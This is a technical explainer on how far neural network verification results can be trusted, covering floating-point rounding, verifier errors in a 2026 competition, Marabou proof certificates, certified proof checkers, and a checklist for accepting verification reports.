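Engineers may reasonably doubt that such bounds can guide decisions, because a bound over a wide region may be far above any sensitivity that occurs in practice, while a tight bound may cover only a tiny neighbourhood. Grese and Pasareanu acknowledge that the usual robustness and sensitivity guarantees apply only to small regions around individual points.

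A proof gives an upper bound on the largest change in output, and a search gives a lower bound, so comparing them helps show how loose the upper bound is. In the example, Lipschitz constants of 4 and 2 are both valid. A search finds two inputs, such as (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0), for which the output changes by twice the distance between them, so 2 can't be improved and 4 is loose. If the bounds are far apart, splitting into more cases or using a smaller region can narrow the gap. If they are close, the network is nearly as sensitive somewhere as the upper bound allows, even if the average effect is small.

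Grese and Pasareanu recommend grouping data points with the same label and verifying the area around the centre of each group. They expect this to produce larger safe regions than checking individual points, but give no measurements. For the medical networks, the results for each patient are more useful than the single tolerance. A clinic could accept the heart-disease network's answer for the 23 patients whose result stays the same under changes of ±10%, and repeat the measurements for the others. It would need to run the check for each new patient too.

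A loose bound can still support a decision, although it may increase the cost. Suppose the example network's output has to be accurate to within 0.1. With K = 2, measuring both inputs to within 0.05 is enough. With K = 4, the engineer would specify 0.025 and might pay for sensors twice as accurate as necessary, but the output would still meet the requirement. An average sensitivity could not justify either specification.

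The objection is stronger for deep networks when the bound must cover their whole domain. Multiplying the layers' constants can give a bound so large that no sensor is accurate enough to satisfy it, and the exact constant may be infeasible to compute. None of the results described here limits the effect of one input across the full domain of an ACAS Xu network. For networks of that size, the practical approach is to divide the domain into the regions that matter and prove a separate bound for each.

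## Checking that the verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, even if the verifier that found it has bugs. A "holds" verdict comes with no such input, so unless the verifier supplies further evidence, the user has to trust its mathematics, arithmetic and code.

A "holds" verdict can be wrong even when the formula expresses the right property. The proof may assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed program rounds, the verifier may round during the proof, or the verifier's code may contain a bug.

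### Rounding in the deployed network

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The claim that the example network's output y is above 1 whenever x2 = 1 and x1 is at least 0.00000001 is true in real arithmetic, where y is 1 + x1. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the smallest permitted x1 gives x1 + x2 = 1.00000001, which rounds to 1. Because x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is 0, so the output is exactly 1 and the claim is false.

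An engineer could allow for an error this small by proving the property with a margin. Large weights or biases can make the error much bigger. Suppose an extra layer replaces x1 with

ReLU(x1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In real arithmetic this is still x1, so the rule "if x1 > 0.25, then high" remains true. But 32-bit numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the sum always rounds to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. At (1, 0) the network outputs 0 instead of 2, and the class is "low".

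A few test runs would expose this fault, because x1 no longer has any effect. Cordeiro and colleagues describe less obvious cases. Jia and Rinard developed a search for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had proved over the real numbers. Zombori and co-workers built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores numerical precision. Conversely, a counterexample over the real numbers may disappear when the deployed program rounds.

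Rounding depends on the order of the additions as well as the number type. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, 0.5 and −100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 0.5. The ONNX format does not fix this order. Parallel processors may change it, and some software libraries choose between convolution algorithms at run time. Quantised networks that use integer arithmetic avoid the ordering problem, but they need different verification methods. Software verifiers could in principle analyse the deployed code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools have difficulty with the size and complexity of neural network code.

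### Rounding in the verifier

The same sum can lead a verifier to accept a false claim. One such claim is that y never exceeds 1 when x2 = 1 and x1 lies between 0 and 0.00000001. This is false over the real numbers, because y reaches 1.00000001. But a tool that calculates its bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gets an upper limit of exactly 1 and reports the claim as proved.

A bounding tool can prevent this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. The upper limit in the example then becomes about 1.0000001, and the tool returns "unknown". In Ladner and colleagues' competition report, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as floating-point sound on conventional processors but make no such claim for its graphics-processor mode.

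Reluplex has a weaker safeguard. It computes with 64-bit numbers, and a large network can require millions of pivots, each of which works with coefficients that earlier pivots have already rounded. Katz and colleagues therefore avoided pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, and added a regular check:

1. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex puts its current values into the original equations and calculates what the variables on the left-hand sides should be.
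2. It adds up the differences between these results and the values it currently holds for those variables.
3. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it returns to the original equations and reaches the current tableau again by a much shorter series of pivots, which accumulates less error.

Most experiments needed at most two such restorations. Katz and colleagues state that the technique increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". The check itself uses floating-point numbers and examines the current assignment, whereas an UNSAT verdict depends on the bounds.

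### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

In the competition's regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported | Correct | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 errors on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
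| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | safeNLP (54), three other benchmarks (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's late bug was in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission, so most of its "violated" verdicts were probably right. On safeNLP, it had 661 errors, and other tools found 662 genuine violations. SobolBox makes errors because it is designed to report "holds" on the basis of a search. The tool descriptions do not explain the errors of NeuralSAT, nnenum or the others. The published totals combine false "holds" verdicts with faulty counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because the organisers' check catches them.

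These counts are a lower limit on the number of errors. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false "holds" verdict goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In a benchmark of 200 robustness queries on image-classifying transformers, ACT reported "holds" for every query and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

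Benchmarks with known answers help close this gap. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, so the organisers know every correct verdict in advance. A counterexample must push one output to at least 1 while keeping another at or below 0. Because these thresholds are exact, a slight rounding error may change a verdict, which could explain some of the errors on this benchmark.

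SoundnessBench contains 60 queries, some of them built around counterexamples that ordinary attacks have difficulty finding. A tool that treats a failed attack as evidence of safety is therefore likely to report some unsafe queries as safe. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and their own tool answered one query incorrectly. It answered the other 59 correctly, with 45 counterexamples and 14 proofs. PyRAT found the same number of proofs but only seven counterexamples, and it made no errors because it left the remaining queries open.

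Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. If a tool calculates that a neuron never exceeds 0.5, but some input gives it a value of 0.6, the bound is wrong, whatever the final verdict. ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs in this way, but it still had ten errors, so the comparison does not catch everything.

### Checking counterexamples without tolerance

Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specified conditions by up to a small fixed tolerance. The organisers meant to allow for rounding, but a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region being checked. In the example, y never exceeds 2 on the box [−1,1]². With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002. The rules would then accept both one tool's proof that y never exceeds 2 on the box and another tool's counterexample.

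Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the original conditions exactly, so (1.0001, 0) no longer counts. They ignore the output that the tool reports and run the network themselves, with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a conventional processor. The result leads to one of three outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" loses points.
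- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot be used against other tools.
- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

This removes the contradiction over inputs without penalising small differences in how programs round outputs. The reference run also rounds, so a case very close to the threshold could still give a different result on another machine.

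### Certificates for "holds" verdicts

A proof certificate makes a "holds" verdict checkable, somewhat as a counterexample does for a "violated" verdict. The verifier records why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program checks the record. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof certificates to the Marabou verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. To their knowledge, no neural network verifier had offered them before.

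The certificate is a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point records which neuron the verifier split on, and each end point contains a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. If the combined equation cannot hold within the bounds, the case at that end point contains no counterexample. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear equations and bounds have no common solution.

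To prove that the example's output stays below 2.5 on the box [−1,1]², the query asks for y ≥ 2.5. Marabou's encoding gives each neuron an extra variable a = h − z, which is never negative and is 0 when the neuron is on. The five equations are

x1 + x2 − z1 = 0,
x1 − x2 − z2 = 0,
h1 + h2 − y = 0,
h1 − z1 − a1 = 0,
h2 − z2 − a2 = 0.

The certificate needs three cases:

| Case | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest possible left side |
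|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1, 0, 1, −1, 0 | x1 + x2 + a1 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both on | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2x1 + a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In each case the left side would have to equal 0, but it is at most −0.5. The checker only needs to confirm these sums and check that the three cases cover every possibility.

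The multipliers do not have to be exact, so rounding in the verifier does much less harm. If the verifier records 0.99 instead of 1 as the first multiplier in the last row, the left side still cannot exceed −0.48. Any multipliers that produce a negative limit are a valid proof, provided the checker calculates correctly.

The first row also uses the bound h2 ≤ 2, which does not follow from the linear equations alone. The second equation gives z2 ≤ 2, and the ReLU then gives h2 ≤ 2. Marabou records this kind of step as a lemma with its own multipliers, and the checker has a separate rule for the ReLU part.

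#### Time and proof size

Recording certificates for ACAS Xu properties increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Recording succeeded in almost all cases, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query. The full slowdown may be larger, because some of a verifier's optimisations do not support proof recording and have to be switched off.

The proof's size is the greater difficulty. The tree grows with the number of splits, and Marabou also stores many lemmas that the final proof never uses. In the example, it might also record h1 ≤ 2, which none of the three cases needs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that removes such lemmas while the verifier is still running. When a case closes, the algorithm uses the signs in the combined equation to identify which bounds the contradiction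 uses and which lemmas supplied them. It then traces the lemmas that those lemmas depend on, and a further step looks for a smaller set that still produces the contradiction.

Averaged over each benchmark, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The extra time is worthwhile if someone has to store the proof or check it repeatedly.

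#### Who checks the checker

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker is simpler than the verifier, but it could still round wrongly or contain a bug. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker's developers proved properties of the checker and of the mathematics it relies on, including the use of Farkas's lemma.

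Precise arithmetic makes such a checker slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose between verified data structures and faster ones. Users could also accept parts of a proof without checking them, so a report that mentions a certified checker should state which mode the checker ran in.

Even a perfect checker would not catch errors caused by the difference between real and 32-bit arithmetic, the first problem in this section. The claim that y > 1 whenever x2 = 1 and x1 ≥ 0.00000001 has a valid certificate over the real numbers, but it is false for the 32-bit program. Certificates are also far from universal. In their 2025 comparison of tools, Cordeiro and colleagues credited Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, with producing them. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers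 as a long-term goal.

### Certificates for a smaller network

Some verifiers merge neurons to shrink the network before checking it. Elboher and colleagues' 2025 method produces two separate proofs for such a verifier, one that the property holds on the smaller network and one that the smaller network over-approximates the original.

The example network reduces to y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 1] on [0,1]². A program checks this reduction by confirming that the remaining neuron still has its original weights and that h2 lies between 0 and 1. Since h2's outgoing weight is 1, the added interval must be [0, 1]. For a deeper network, the program repeats this check layer by layer.

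Marabou cannot take an interval as a bias, so the method encodes it either as a pair of inequalities, h1 ≤ y ≤ h1 + 1, or as an extra input p between 0 and 1, with y = h1 + p. Marabou can then verify the smaller network and record an ordinary certificate. To save time, any fast verifier can do the search first, and Marabou has to produce a proof only once a small enough network gives UNSAT.

A slip in the paper's worked example shows why the translation needs checking too. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the query for Marabou uses −0.05 to 0.45, which the paper gives earlier as the range of the whole output. A proof of that query would not cover the original network. A checker would catch this error if it recalculated the interval and compared it with the one in the query.

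Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs, but they present the method as work in progress and had not yet implemented or measured it. The second proof adds to the total, so the saving depends on how many case splits the reduction avoids.

### A checklist for accepting a verification report

- **Counterexamples:** Run each one on the deployed program, and confirm that the input lies exactly within the stated range.
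- **Status of each "holds" verdict:** Find out whether it rests on a proof or on a search. Count timeouts and "unknown" as unproved.
- **The query:** Check that some input satisfies the input conditions, and that units and scaling match the network file.
- **The network:** Confirm that the verified file contains the same weights and operations as the deployed program, including any conversion to ONNX or lower precision.
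- **Arithmetic:** Ask which number type and hardware the verifier and the deployed program use, and whether the verifier rounds its bounds outwards.
- **Margin:** Compare the distance between the proved bound and the threshold with the largest rounding error the deployed program could make. If nobody has bounded that error, the proof covers only the real-number network.
- **Certificate:** If there is one, check it with a separate program, preferably one that uses exact arithmetic, and confirm that it skips no part of the proof.
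- **No certificate:** Repeat the query with a verifier that works differently and shares little code with the first, and run a strong attack as well.
- **Abstraction:** If the verifier worked on a smaller network, ask for the proof that it covers the original.
- **Track record:** Look up how the exact version of the tool performed on benchmarks with known answers. Then give it a few false properties of the network in question and see whether it ever answers "holds".
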